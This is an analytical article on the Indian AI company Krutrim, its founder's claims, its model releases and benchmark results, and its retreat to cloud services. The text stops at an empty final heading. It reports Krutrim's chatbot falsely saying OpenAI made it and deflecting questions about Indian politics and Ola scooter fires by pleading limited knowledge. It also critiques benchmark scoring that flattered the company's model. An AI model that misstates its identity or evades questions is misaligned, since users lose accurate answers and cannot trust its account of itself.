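# Krutrim's AI models: what Bhavish Aggarwal claimed and what outside scrutiny found

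## What did Aggarwal claim for Krutrim, and what did the company release?

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company that Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola and the scooter maker Ola Electric, started in 2023. The name is Sanskrit for "artificial". Aggarwal presented Krutrim as the maker of India's own language models, and in January 2024 investors valued it at $1 billion, which made it the country's first AI "unicorn" (a private startup worth at least that much). It later released a chatbot, two language models that anyone can download, and an assistant app. By the spring of 2026 it had paused its work on models and was selling cloud computing instead. Users and researchers have disputed how good the models were. They have also disputed how Indian the models were, since the second builds on a design by the French company Mistral AI.

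A large language model is a program trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which lets it write, answer questions and translate. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. The architecture is the design of the model's layers, including their sizes, and one developer can copy another's architecture without taking the weights. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, uses a very large body of text. Training a model "from scratch" means starting this stage with random weights instead of using someone else's trained model as a base model. Fine-tuning is smaller, later training that teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions or adapts it to a particular use. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for others to download, run and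 adapt.

"Sovereign model" is a looser term, for a model that a country can call its own. People disagree about whether this requires domestic training, domestic data or control, or only computers located in the country. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), wants homegrown models "trained on Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts". Both a model trained from scratch and an adapted foreign model could fit that description.

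### The reply to Sam Altman

At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, whether an Indian startup could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. According to Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim Take On ChatGPT*, the hypothetical startup had $10 million to spend. DailyAI reported that Altman answered, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," but added that "it's your job to like trying anyway". Indian coverage mostly focused on the first remark.

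Sil's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*, an article for the Indian startup news site Inc42, presents the founding of Krutrim as a response to Altman's remarks. The article says Aggarwal declared that an Indian company would one day prove Altman wrong, and set about incorporating Krutrim in the following weeks and months. The dates don't fit well, because Aggarwal and Krishnamurthy Venugopala Tenneti, a board member of Ola's parent company, launched Krutrim SI Designs in April 2023, according to Firstpost's *What is Krutrim AI, India’s ChatGPT alternative?* (2024). That was two months before Altman spoke. Inc42 also names a different founder as responding straight away, Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho, who announced plans for a language model.

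Aggarwal's best-documented reply came a year later, in a July 2024 interview with the news agency ANI, which the newspaper India Tribune carried under the headline *One day, we'll say ‘tumse nah ho payega’*. The Hindi phrase, which means "you won't be able to do it", was Aggarwal's paraphrase of Altman, and he hoped to go to the Bay Area one day and say it back. He called Altman's remark "genuinely wrong" and a symptom of a "white man burden" in Californian technology. He was more measured about Krutrim, describing what it had released so far as "a small model" and hoping for a frontier model, one of the ChatGPT type, "in about a year or so".

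### The launch claims of December 2023

Aggarwal unveiled the first Krutrim model in Bengaluru on 15 December 2023. Northeast Herald's *Ola's Bhavish Aggarwal unveils India-first AI model Krutrim* (2023) quotes a post from that day that read "India's own AI, the journey begins today!" On stage, Aggarwal had the model welcome guests in English, write a Tamil poem and a Bengali ode to the monsoon, and produce some code. Aggarwal told the audience, "It's uniquely Indian," according to Bangkok Post's *AI chatbots move beyond English*.

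Aggarwal said the model was "not just a wrapper on some existing API" or "just a little bit of fine-tuning", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Ola Unveils ChatGPT Clone, Calls it Krutrim*. (An API is the connection through which one company's software uses another's model.) He called it foundational work that changed "the math and the algorithms of the models" to suit Indian languages. Ravi Jain, Krutrim's head of strategy, spoke more modestly to the Economic Times, in remarks quoted by Firstpost: "We take inspiration from all architectures that are open source." Jain said the team had modified those designs heavily and done all the pre-training itself. Both statements can be true if Krutrim borrowed part of the design but trained the weights itself, and the company's later documents describe the first model that way. Krutrim labels it "Trained from scratch" on its download page. The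 technical paper, *Krutrim LLM* by Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues (2025), describes a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with several published refinements.

The other launch claims reached the public in several versions:

- Two trillion training tokens. Aggarwal and the company both gave this figure, and the paper repeats it. BW Disrupt's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Unveils Startup Krutrim* had Aggarwal saying that all two trillion were specific to Indian languages. That is a paraphrase, and a wrong one: Kallappa and colleagues put the Indic part (text in the languages of India) at "hundreds of billions", so perhaps a tenth of the total or somewhat more.
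- Twenty times more Indic tokens than any other model. D'Cruze (2023), in *'India’s own AI' Krutrim unveiled by Ola CEO Bhavish Aggarwal*, attributes this to the company. Since OpenAI does not publish the make-up of its training data, Krutrim could hardly have checked it against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- Better Indic performance than GPT-4. D'Cruze gives this too as a company claim, with no limit on the languages. Analytics India Magazine attributes it to Aggarwal, for "various Indic languages". In domain-b's *Ola’s Bhavish Aggarwal unveils multilingual AI chatbot `Krutrim’* Aggarwal's claim covers six languages, fewer than the ten in which the model could write. All three are paraphrases.

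Krutrim published almost nothing at the time that outsiders could use to check its claims. In the business daily Mint, Das (2023) noted in *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy* that the firm had not clearly said where its data came from. Analytics India Magazine complained that Krutrim had not published a research paper or said how many chips it used. The magazine found it "intriguing" that the company had built a language model in three months, and suspected a marketing gimmick to attract funding.

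The complaint about disclosure was fair, but the three months are less odd than they looked. A common estimate of training effort is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For seven billion parameters and two trillion tokens, that comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations, close to the 10²³ that Kallappa and colleagues later reported. An Nvidia H100, the chip they used, can sustain about 400 trillion operations a second in this kind of work, so a hundred would finish in under four weeks. Krutrim dates the training to October and November 2023, which was enough time for a company with the data ready and the money to rent the chips.

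### Why an Indian model?

Indic languages make up about 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training, while India has about 18% of the world's people. Kallappa and colleagues say that models trained on such text lean towards Western contexts and handle Indian languages badly. They add that a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, breaks Indian words into many small pieces if its developers built it around English. The same sentence then takes more tokens in Hindi or Tamil than in English, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run and leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. Krutrim trained a new tokenizer on English and Indic text to avoid this.

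Aggarwal argued on grounds of fairness and culture, telling Inc42 that about 20% of the data in AI models should be Indian. Because it is not, Aggarwal said, the models produce "a caricature of India", even in how they draw a sari. In the 2024 India Tribune interview, Aggarwal gave the example of ChatGPT, saying it draws on the New York Times to answer questions about India. Krutrim had hired Sanskrit PhDs to steer its training towards primary sources such as the Vedas and the Mahabharata.

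The gap in language data is real, but the 1% figure supports less than Aggarwal concluded from it. It measures the language of the text, and Indians publish a great deal online in English, so it is weak evidence of how much a model can learn about Indian history or law. It is much better evidence that a model will write Odia or Assamese poorly. A shortage of Indic text also doesn't by itself require a developer to start from scratch. In the same week as Krutrim's launch, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI released OpenHathi, a Hindi model adapted from an openly available one. Kallappa and colleagues reply that such models mostly handle one or two languages and lack Indic knowledge. That was a reasonable objection to the adapted models of early 2024, but it concerns how much Indic text their makers had added, and a developer with more of it could overcome these limits while still starting from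 a foreign model.

### What came out, and when

Krutrim closed its first funding round in January 2024, raising $50 million from Matrix Partners India and others at a $1 billion valuation. By then the public had seen a demonstration and a sign-up page.

Krutrim released the chatbot as a public beta on 26 February 2024, a month after the date given at the launch. In his announcement, quoted in Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Unicorn Krutrim Launches Its Chatbot*, Aggarwal called it "a start for us and our first generation product". He warned of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, but promised that they would be "much lower for Indian contexts than other global platforms". This is the most testable of his directly quoted claims, though he put no number on it. Users began posting errors within hours, and the company's account apologised the same day for "incorrect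 information" (BestMediaInfo, 2024). According to Analytics India Magazine, the company also acknowledged that the model's training data "is limited". In March, Jain defended the beta as the way to find such faults. "Any AI model will have a hallucination problem. It's a probabilistic model," Jain says in Gupta's *Krutrim AI models improving almost every week, says company executive*.

Outsiders could talk to the chatbot for another year before they could download the model behind it, Krutrim-1, which has 7 billion parameters. Krutrim gives the model's release date as 31 January 2024, but the company published the weights only on 4 February 2025, together with those of the 12-billion-parameter Krutrim-2. Krutrim states that the newer model "is built on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture" and dates its training to December 2024 and January 2025. The company put the weights on Hugging Face,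 the main public site for sharing models, under a licence it wrote itself. At the same time it released models for speech, images and translation, and BharatBench, its own benchmarks (fixed test questions with a scoring rule) for Indian languages.

In the company's press release, which AIwire published as *Krutrim Secures $230M for AI Research in India, Launches New Frontier Lab* (2025), Aggarwal conceded that "we are behind global benchmarks" but pointed to good progress over the previous year. The release announced $230 million of investment, in equity and debt, and a commitment of $1.2 billion by the following year. Krutrim AI Labs made a bolder claim on its product page, *India's Frontier AI Research Lab*, that Krutrim-2 outperforms models five to ten times its size on Indic tasks. Both statements can be true, since the first is about general ability and the second is about Indian languages.

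At the launch in December 2023, the company said that Krutrim Pro, a more powerful model that would take text, speech and images together, would follow in the next quarter. Krutrim Pro does not appear in the list of milestones that Krutrim AI Labs drew up in February 2025, which does include separate vision and speech models from April and July 2024.

The last consumer release was Kruti, an assistant app, in mid-2025. The company called it India's first agentic AI, meaning that it could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It booked cabs, paid bills and worked in 13 Indian languages, according to Rediff's *Krutrim Bets On India-First AI*. Sunit Singh, who ran the product side, expected links to local services to set it apart from ChatGPT and Gemini, a different pitch from offering a better language model. Krutrim's *Say hello to Kruti* conceded that the first chatbot had been "prone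 to industry errors like hallucinations and limited context windows". A context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once.

### The retreat from model building

Kruti lasted less than a year. Sil reports that its website and app have stopped working and that Krutrim has paused work on both language models and chips. According to Sil's unnamed sources, Krutrim's staff fell from more than 550 people in August 2025 to roughly 150 to 160 by March 2026, with the latest cuts falling on the AI research, linguistics and semiconductor teams. The founding head of AI, Chandra Khatri, has also left. Krutrim declined to comment on the departures.

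The company describes the same period as a realignment. In May 2026 it said it had moved money and people into cloud services in late 2025 and paused chip design to do so, according to Rediff's *Krutrim's Strategic Pivot* (2026), which carried a report from the news agency PTI. It reported revenue of about 3 billion rupees for the financial year to March 2026, three times the previous year's, and its first annual net profit, at a margin of over 10%. It also said it did not immediately need outside funding, including from Aggarwal.

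These are the company's own figures, and they don't show who the customers are. In the previous financial year, almost 90% of Krutrim's revenue of about 1 billion rupees came from Ola group companies, according to the financial report that Sil cites. Krutrim now claims more than 25 enterprise clients but had not named any new ones when Sil wrote. Another Ola company was due to move its computing to Krutrim's cloud. Some of the growth may therefore have come from Aggarwal's other businesses.

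## Why did the first chatbot say that OpenAI had made it, and what else did it get wrong?

Some people who tried the beta on 26 February 2024 asked the chatbot about itself. Hiral (2024), in *'I'm created by OpenAI,' says AI bot unveiled by Ola's Bhavish*, quotes one reply: "I am an artificial intelligence created by OpenAI." Benzinga (2024) describes other screenshots in which the chatbot called itself GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that then ran the free version of ChatGPT. One user, writing in Hindi, accused Ola of putting its own sticker on ChatGPT. That would make Krutrim a wrapper, a product that passes questions to another company's model and shows the answers under its own name. Another user joked that Krutrim had downloaded an open model and forgotten to fine-tune it. Unlike a wrapper, such a model would run on Krutrim's own computers, but with another developer's weights.

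The chatbot also got facts wrong, and NDTV (2024) collected examples. Asked who won the 1983 Cricket World Cup, it named the West Indies, the team that India beat in the final. When a user asked a leading question about China winning, it replied that China had defeated Australia on 15 October 2021. Asked about a 2014 election, it said that Hillary Clinton had beaten Donald Trump that year, when the United States held no presidential election. Bose (2025), in *Everyone’s asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI*, adds that it struggled to say who killed Mahatma Gandhi and who was India's first female prime minister.

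Analytics India Magazine's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations* found that the chatbot also confused Assamese with Bengali, which uses the same script, and Marathi with Hindi. The article reported the same confusion in GPT-3.5.

Aggarwal had promised that the chatbot would hallucinate less on Indian subjects than global platforms did, so the cricket answer was especially embarrassing. But we can't work out an error rate from it. People post a chatbot's failures and ignore its correct answers, and none of these users tested it and its rivals on the same large set of questions.

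### The company's explanation

Pratik Desai, founder of the farming chatbot KissanAI, advised Krutrim's team on X to replace mentions of OpenAI in its dataset with Krutrim, or to use "DPO". He almost certainly meant direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, though Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola’s Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* expands the term as "Differential Privacy Optimization". Krutrim replied on the first night, thanking Desai and blaming "a data leakage issue from one of the open-source datasets" used in fine-tuning. Data leakage usually means that test questions have got into the training data, but here the company seems to have meant that another model's answers had.

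The reply went up at about 11:20 pm in India, based on the time encoded in its X post number. That was a little over four hours after the user's post that the magazine embeds. Four hours is fast for finding a root cause, but plausible, since searching a fine-tuning dataset for the word "OpenAI" takes minutes. The company didn't name the dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the search.

Krutrim later gave a somewhat different account on its page for Krutrim-2. It blamed "the prevalence of synthetic web data", meaning text that other models wrote, and the small model's "lesser capacity to alignment", meaning that the model was harder to train to behave as intended. Krutrim said these led to "a tendency of confirmation bias" and hallucinations that other labs had built the model.

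The two accounts are compatible, but the first probably explains more. Krutrim says the model's training data ends in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's writing can have made up only a tiny share of the two trillion tokens of pre-training text. A fine-tuning set could easily contain a lot of it. Confirmation bias may still have contributed to some of the screenshots, because a model that agrees with leading questions will also agree that OpenAI made it.

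### How ChatGPT's text gives another model a false identity

Fine-tuning a chatbot takes thousands of example requests, each paired with a good answer. Paying people to write these examples is slow and expensive, so from early 2023 researchers and hobbyists generated them with OpenAI's models or saved their own ChatGPT conversations, and put the collections online. In some of these conversations, ChatGPT names OpenAI when a user asks who made it, or describes itself as OpenAI's language model when it declines a request. Unless someone removes these sentences, the next model is trained on them.

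Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For each example, the loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the answer, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose an answer in the training data reads "I was created by OpenAI", and the model gives "OpenAI" a probability of 5% after the first four words. That token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 90% it would add only 0.1, so training adjusts the weights to make "OpenAI" more likely. The procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true of the model being trained.

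The model also has no separate record of who made it. It answers "Who are you?" as it answers everything else, by predicting likely text. A typical fine-tuning set has few examples that deal with this question, so a small number of ChatGPT's answers can determine the model's response. Developers can prevent this by adding examples with the right name, or by putting the name in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Kallappa and colleagues list "Chat Bot Self-Identification" among their fine-tuning tasks, but don't say whether they added it before or after the beta.

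Experiments support the general mechanism. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented conversations that reinforced a false fact, such as bad baking advice, and the models adopted it. The effect was weaker when the models were trained only on the assistant's half of each conversation, which is the standard practice. However, the falsehoods were planted deliberately and were not about the model's own identity.

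Other companies' models have made the same mistake. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and directed a user to an OpenAI link. iFlytek denied repackaging ChatGPT and blamed common training data, much as Krutrim did. Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. Google is very unlikely to have been secretly reselling Baidu's model, so this case is good evidence that a model can misidentify itself without being a repackaged version of another.

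Li and colleagues also put identity questions to 27 models, not including Krutrim, and found confusion in seven. They then compared how often the confused models and the models they were confused with used each part of speech when answering the same questions. The patterns differed, so they concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying. The method can't establish that, because part-of-speech counts are a crude way to detect copying, and some unrelated models looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. Li and colleagues also assumed that developers were acting in good faith, which Krutrim's critics doubted.

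Newer chatbots also misidentify themselves. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 newer models with indirect questions, such as what a museum label about the model would say. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, directly gave a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano almost never did. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate for Moonshot AI's Kimi fell from 61% to 11% between two versions, which suggests that developers can largely fix the fault. Krishna and Jain call their evidence correlative, meaning that it may point to training on another model's answers but doesn't prove that this happened.

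### Was the chatbot a wrapper?

The chatbot's answer that OpenAI had made it is good evidence that OpenAI's text or model was involved somewhere, but does little to show which. A wrapper around GPT-3.5 might well say this, but so might an independent model trained on ChatGPT's conversations. According to Benzinga, users also complained that the chatbot's knowledge stopped where GPT-3.5's did, although Krutrim's data ran to 2023. Training on ChatGPT's conversations could explain that too, because ChatGPT often mentioned its cut-off date.

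The chatbot's factual errors count against the charge that it was simply GPT-3.5, which made plenty of mistakes but is unlikely to have missed the winner of the 1983 World Cup. Users also posted examples of Krutrim failing elementary maths. Those failures are consistent with the company having a weak model of its own. In Krutrim's own later testing, Krutrim-1 scored 7% on a set of school maths problems.

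The release of the weights and the paper a year later provided stronger evidence. Anyone can run the released model on their own computer without connecting to OpenAI, so this model, at least, is not a wrapper around OpenAI's. That still leaves open whether Krutrim trained it or adapted someone else's model.

Kallappa and colleagues report that they scraped text from the web and added public collections, including books, Wikipedia and the medical archive PubMed, then removed duplicates, very short passages and low-quality text. They pre-trained the model using the company's own tokenizer, then ran a second round of training to add languages and knowledge. They suggest starting that round with one part old data to three parts new, so that the model doesn't forget what it has learned. They followed this with instruction tuning and then direct preference optimization, using about 20,000 examples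 on safety.

Krutrim reports that training on short texts alone seemed to stop the model from learning Hindi properly, and that training on long texts alone had a similar effect on Gujarati. A company could invent such details, but they sound like they came from experience because they would be odd things to make up.

The files offer a better check, because the sizes of a model's layers are hard to disguise. Krutrim lists 32 layers with a width of 4,608 and a vocabulary of 70,400 tokens, which gives about 7.35 billion parameters if the rest of the design is standard. The three weight files that Krutrim uploaded total 14.7 gigabytes, which matches that count at two bytes per parameter. The obvious candidates for copying, Meta's Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and MPT-7B from the American company MosaicML, all have a width of 4,096 and smaller vocabularies. Their weights would not fit into Krutrim's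 layers without substantial reworking, and nothing in the published material suggests that Krutrim did this.

Krutrim borrowed code from MPT. Several of the files carry MPT's name, and the paper describes features that MPT also offers, including its way of tracking the position of words. This matches Ravi Jain's earlier statement about taking inspiration from open-source architectures. The evidence makes it likely that Krutrim pre-trained Krutrim-1 itself, using a borrowed design, and fine-tuned it on data that included some text from ChatGPT.

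None of this proves which model answered users in February 2024, because Krutrim kept changing the chatbot before it published the weights. The company could have sent some questions to an outside model, though no evidence has emerged that it did. Server logs from the first week would show which model answered. The hidden instructions the model received at first are also unclear. Within days of the launch, Analytics India Magazine's reporters found that the chatbot would not discuss OpenAI or other companies' models such as Llama, and they took this for deliberate programming. A rule like that hides a false identity without removing it from the weights. Telecomlive's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* reports that the chatbot was again naming OpenAI as its maker the year after the launch, when the Chinese model DeepSeek was in the news.

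### How often was it wrong?

Krutrim's own figures are worse than the company's phrase "some hallucinations" suggested. Kallappa and colleagues report that the model, after basic instruction tuning, gave false facts on around 33% of factual questions. When a question was misleading or contained a false statement, the model went along with the error around 14% of the time, as the chatbot did in its answer about China's World Cup.

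They responded by fine-tuning the model further for use with web search. This taught it to answer only from the sources supplied, to point out ambiguities and errors in a question, and to decline when the sources held no answer. To measure the effect, the company's graders marked answers to real users' questions as good, bad or "refrained", which covered refusals and answers with no relevant information. The graders also marked answers from two rival search assistants, which the paper doesn't name. Kallappa and colleagues give only the percentages of good and bad answers for each system, so the "refrained" column here is calculated by subtracting those from 100.

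| System | Accurate | Wrong | Refused or no relevant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim, launch version | 68.67% | 18.93% | 12.40% |
| Krutrim, later version | 79.13% | 7.47% | 13.40% |
| Search assistant 1 | 80.87% | 19.17% | none (figures sum to 100.04%) |
| Search assistant 2 | 77.43% | 6.13% | 16.44% |

Krutrim's chatbot seems to have improved between versions rather than just refused more questions, since its errors fell by more than eleven percentage points while its refusals rose by only one. Of the questions each answered, the launch version got about 22% wrong, the later version about 9%, and the second search assistant 7%. The 33% figure is not directly comparable with the launch version's 18.93%, because the graded test also included misleading questions and requests to write something.

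Krutrim chose the questions and graded the answers, and the paper does not say how many questions there were or whether the graders knew which system they were marking. These are reasons to be cautious about the later version's near-tie with its rivals, but they matter less for the launch version's poor result, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. The launch version made errors about as often as the first assistant and three times as often as the second. The paper does not report results for Indian subjects separately, but the questions came from real users of a chatbot aimed at India. Even Krutrim's own test therefore does not support the promise of "much lower" hallucination for the launch version.

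Some refusals had little to do with missing knowledge. In January 2025 Bose asked the chatbot why India had slipped in the press freedom index under Narendra Modi, and which criminal charges Home Minister Amit Shah had been cleared of. Both times it replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited. When asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire, it recommended the Ola Cabs and Ola Electric websites.

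## Do the test results support the claims?

At the launch, Krutrim said its first model beat GPT-4 in Indian languages. But when Kallappa and colleagues published their results, they left GPT-4 out. On Indic tests, they compared Krutrim-1 with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 and with three small models other developers had adapted for Hindi, Kannada and Tamil. On English tests, they compared it only with Meta's Llama 2 7B.

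Krutrim's team says it omitted Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, two stronger open models, because their developers had used far more computing and data and because neither model does well in Indic languages. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing is a fair way to judge how well a team trained its model, and Llama 2 7B is a good match, since Meta also used two trillion tokens. But that comparison doesn't help a user decide which model to choose. And if Llama 3 and Mistral 7B really are weak in Indic languages, including them in the Indic tables would have helped Krutrim's case.

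Krutrim-1 beat Llama 2 on 10 of the 16 English tasks, with an average score of 0.569 against 0.552. (The printed rows average 0.561 and 0.545, which hardly changes the gap.) That made it roughly equal to a model Meta had released five months before Krutrim's launch, a respectable result for a new company. The lead may be smaller than reported. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, the paper lists Krutrim-1 at 0.51 and Llama 2 at 0.47, but a later table on Krutrim's download page lists Krutrim-1 at 0.47.

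### How BERTScore flattered the first model

The Indic results look much stronger, partly because of how Kallappa and colleagues scored them. For several tests they used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. It uses BERT, a small language model from Google, to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each token in the tested model's answer with the most similar token in the reference answer, and the average similarity is the precision, *P*. Matching each reference token with the most similar token in the model's answer gives the recall, *R*. The final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which approaches 1 when the texts mean the same.

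Kallappa and colleagues illustrate BERTScore with "Here is the footwear" and "Here are the shoes". Only two of the four words match, "here" and "the", so a measure that counts matching words gives 0.5. BERTScore gives 0.86. That score could come from similarities of 0.95 for "here" and "here", 0.85 for "is" and "are", 0.90 for "the" and "the", and 0.74 for "footwear" and "shoes", which average 0.86 (these similarities are my own illustrative numbers). Each token has the same partner in both directions, so *P*, *R* and the final score are all 0.86.

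This scoring method suits translations and summaries, where many wordings are correct, but it works badly when a word or two decides whether an answer is right. For example, "The West Indies won the 1983 World Cup" would still get a high score against the correct answer, "India won the 1983 World Cup", because the two sentences share most of their tokens.

IndicCOPA tests common sense by describing a situation and asking the model to pick the more plausible of two causes or effects. Kallappa and colleagues scored the answers by BERTScore and reported 0.83 to 0.89 for Krutrim's model across eight languages, against 0.70 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5. Krutrim's later table reports plain accuracy of 0.51 for the same model, and guessing would get 0.50.

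A model could have earned the higher figures by guessing. Suppose the wrong option has a BERTScore of 0.70 against the right one. Random picks would then score 1 half the time and 0.70 the other half, for an average of 0.85. GPT-3.5 could have chosen correctly and still scored lower because it reworded its answer or added an explanation.

The scoring is not the only difference. Kallappa and colleagues showed the model three solved examples before each IndicCOPA question, while the later test showed none, which is hard on small models. Mistral's NeMo instruct model, a much stronger one in English, managed only 0.58 without examples. The missing examples may also explain the drop on IndicSentiment, where both sources report accuracy:

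| Test of Krutrim-1 | Paper, by language | Later company table | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicCOPA (cause and effect) | 0.83–0.89, BERTScore | 0.51, accuracy | 0.50 |
| IndicSentiment (positive or negative) | 0.94–0.97, accuracy | 0.65, accuracy | 0.50 |
| IndicXParaphrase (same meaning or not) | 0.61–0.97, accuracy | 0.67, accuracy | 0.50 |
| IndicQA (questions about a passage) | 0.58–0.83, BERTScore | 0.90, BERTScore | not applicable |

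The paper also contains plain mistakes. It gives GPT-3.5 the same seven scores for translation as for recognising paraphrases, from 0.72 in Bengali down to 0.34 in Telugu, although the two tasks use different measures. Someone almost certainly copied the row. The error is probably in the paraphrase table, because the accompanying text has Krutrim-1 ahead in every language except Bengali, while the table has it ahead in Bengali too, by 0.91 to 0.72. The text also claims a lead of more than 0.8 over GPT-3.5 on sentiment in Tamil and Telugu, but the table shows leads of 0.43 and 0.42.

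Krutrim's later table comes closer to testing the launch claim because it includes GPT-4o, which beats Krutrim-1 on all ten Indic tests and all seven of Krutrim's own BharatBench tasks. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, which was about GPT-4, because OpenAI released GPT-4o five months after the launch. But Krutrim-1 scored 0.51 on a two-choice test, about what guessing would score, so it is very unlikely to have beaten GPT-4 on that test.

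Outside researchers also found a Krutrim model far behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents about 80,000 multiple-choice questions in English and ten Indian languages, mostly from Indian exams, on subjects such as regional history, festivals and law. Krutrim-Spectre-v2, a closed model that the researchers reached through an API, got 42.3% right, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. Krutrim-Spectre-v2 came before Krutrim-2, and its relation to Krutrim-1 is unclear.

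The same results offer some support for Krutrim's approach. Its model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in all ten Indian languages but lost by 13 points in English, as one would expect if the extra Indic text had helped. But Google's Gemma 2 9B beat it in all eleven languages. Verma and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma five solved examples but gave Krutrim's model and GPT-4o none, so they may have understated how well Krutrim's model compares with Llama and Gemma.

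### Krutrim-2 against NeMo and larger models

Krutrim tested Krutrim-2 against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of NeMo. These are some of the results:

| Test | NeMo instruct | Krutrim-2 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.72 | 0.62 | – | – |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
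| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| IndicCOPA | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| IndicXNLI (logical inference) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| IN22, English into Indian languages | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Krutrim's table shows Krutrim-2 ahead of the NeMo model on 9 of the 13 English, maths and coding tests, all ten Indic tests and all seven BharatBench tasks. OfficeChai, an Indian business news site, however, wrote that Krutrim-2 lost to NeMo on most benchmarks. Krutrim edited the table in stages, so OfficeChai may have seen different figures. But a less complete version on Krutrim's product page, which gives Krutrim-2 only 0.56 on IFEval, also shows it ahead on most rows.

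OfficeChai would have had a point about knowledge. Krutrim-2 scores lower than Mistral's model on MMLU, TriviaQA, GSM8K and NaturalQuestions, four tests that cover facts, exam subjects and maths. Its ten-point deficit on TriviaQA is bigger than any of its gains on common-sense tests. But it is much better in Indian languages, which seems a sensible trade-off for a model meant for India, though an Indian user who mostly asks factual questions in English would have been better off with Mistral's model.

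Krutrim also claimed English performance "equivalent to models 5-10x the size". Llama 3.3 70B is about six times the size of Krutrim-2 and beats it on all seven English, maths and coding tests where the table gives both scores. Krutrim copied the larger models' scores from published sources instead of running the tests itself, and it acknowledges that the prompts and numbers of examples may differ. This makes some of the gaps unreliable, but different prompts are unlikely to account for a 19-point gap on MMLU. The table also gives GPT-4o 0.50 on a science test where Llama gets 0.93, which is probably an error.

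The results better support the claim that Krutrim-2 outperforms such models on Indic tasks. It beats Llama 3.3 on four of the ten Indic tests and loses most of the others narrowly. Its best results are in translation from English into Indian languages, where it ties with GPT-4o on one test and beats every other model in the table on the second. A 12-billion-parameter model that can do this is useful because it costs much less to run than larger models. GPT-4o is still 20 points ahead on logical inference and 11 points ahead on common sense.

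Aggarwal's own announcement of the release was blunter than the press release. He wrote that Krutrim was "nowhere close to global benchmarks yet", and his company's figures for English support that assessment.

### Two scores that need care

HumanEval asks a model to write short Python programs and tests each one. Krutrim gave its model ten attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. Meta and OpenAI reported their scores of 0.88 and 0.90 for a single attempt. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. A model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve about 80% of the problems within ten attempts (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Real problems vary in difficulty, so Krutrim-2's single-attempt score is probably much higher than 15%, but the table doesn't include enough information to calculate it.

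The gain over NeMo also looks suspicious. NeMo solves 74% of school maths problems, so it should manage more than 23% of these programming tasks with ten attempts at each. Krutrim-1 scored zero. Very low scores often mean that the testing software could not extract a working program from a chatty reply. If that happened here, part of Krutrim-2's improvement comes from how it formats its answers.

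Krutrim created BharatBench because most existing Indic tests are translated from English and miss much of Indian language and culture. That is a good reason to build a new test, and Verma and colleagues made the same complaint. But a developer that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model or unintentionally train on similar material, so the results need outside confirmation.

Krutrim correctly advertises that Krutrim-2 came in the top three on five of the seven BharatBench tasks, but all five are scored with BERTScore, on which the models are often almost level. On Indian cultural context, for example, Krutrim-2 scores 0.88, GPT-4o 0.89 and even Krutrim-1 0.86. The other two tasks are scored on accuracy, and Krutrim-2 comes fourth of six on both. It scores 0.76 on classifying texts, where the top three score 0.86 to 0.89, and 0.53 on picking out names, where the top three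 score 0.61 to 0.65.

Krutrim also had people rate answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, which is good practice. It says Krutrim-2 scored highest for relevance to Indian culture. The company doesn't give the number of raters or questions alongside the results, so it is hard to judge how reliable the results are.

### Does Krutrim-2 understand India better?

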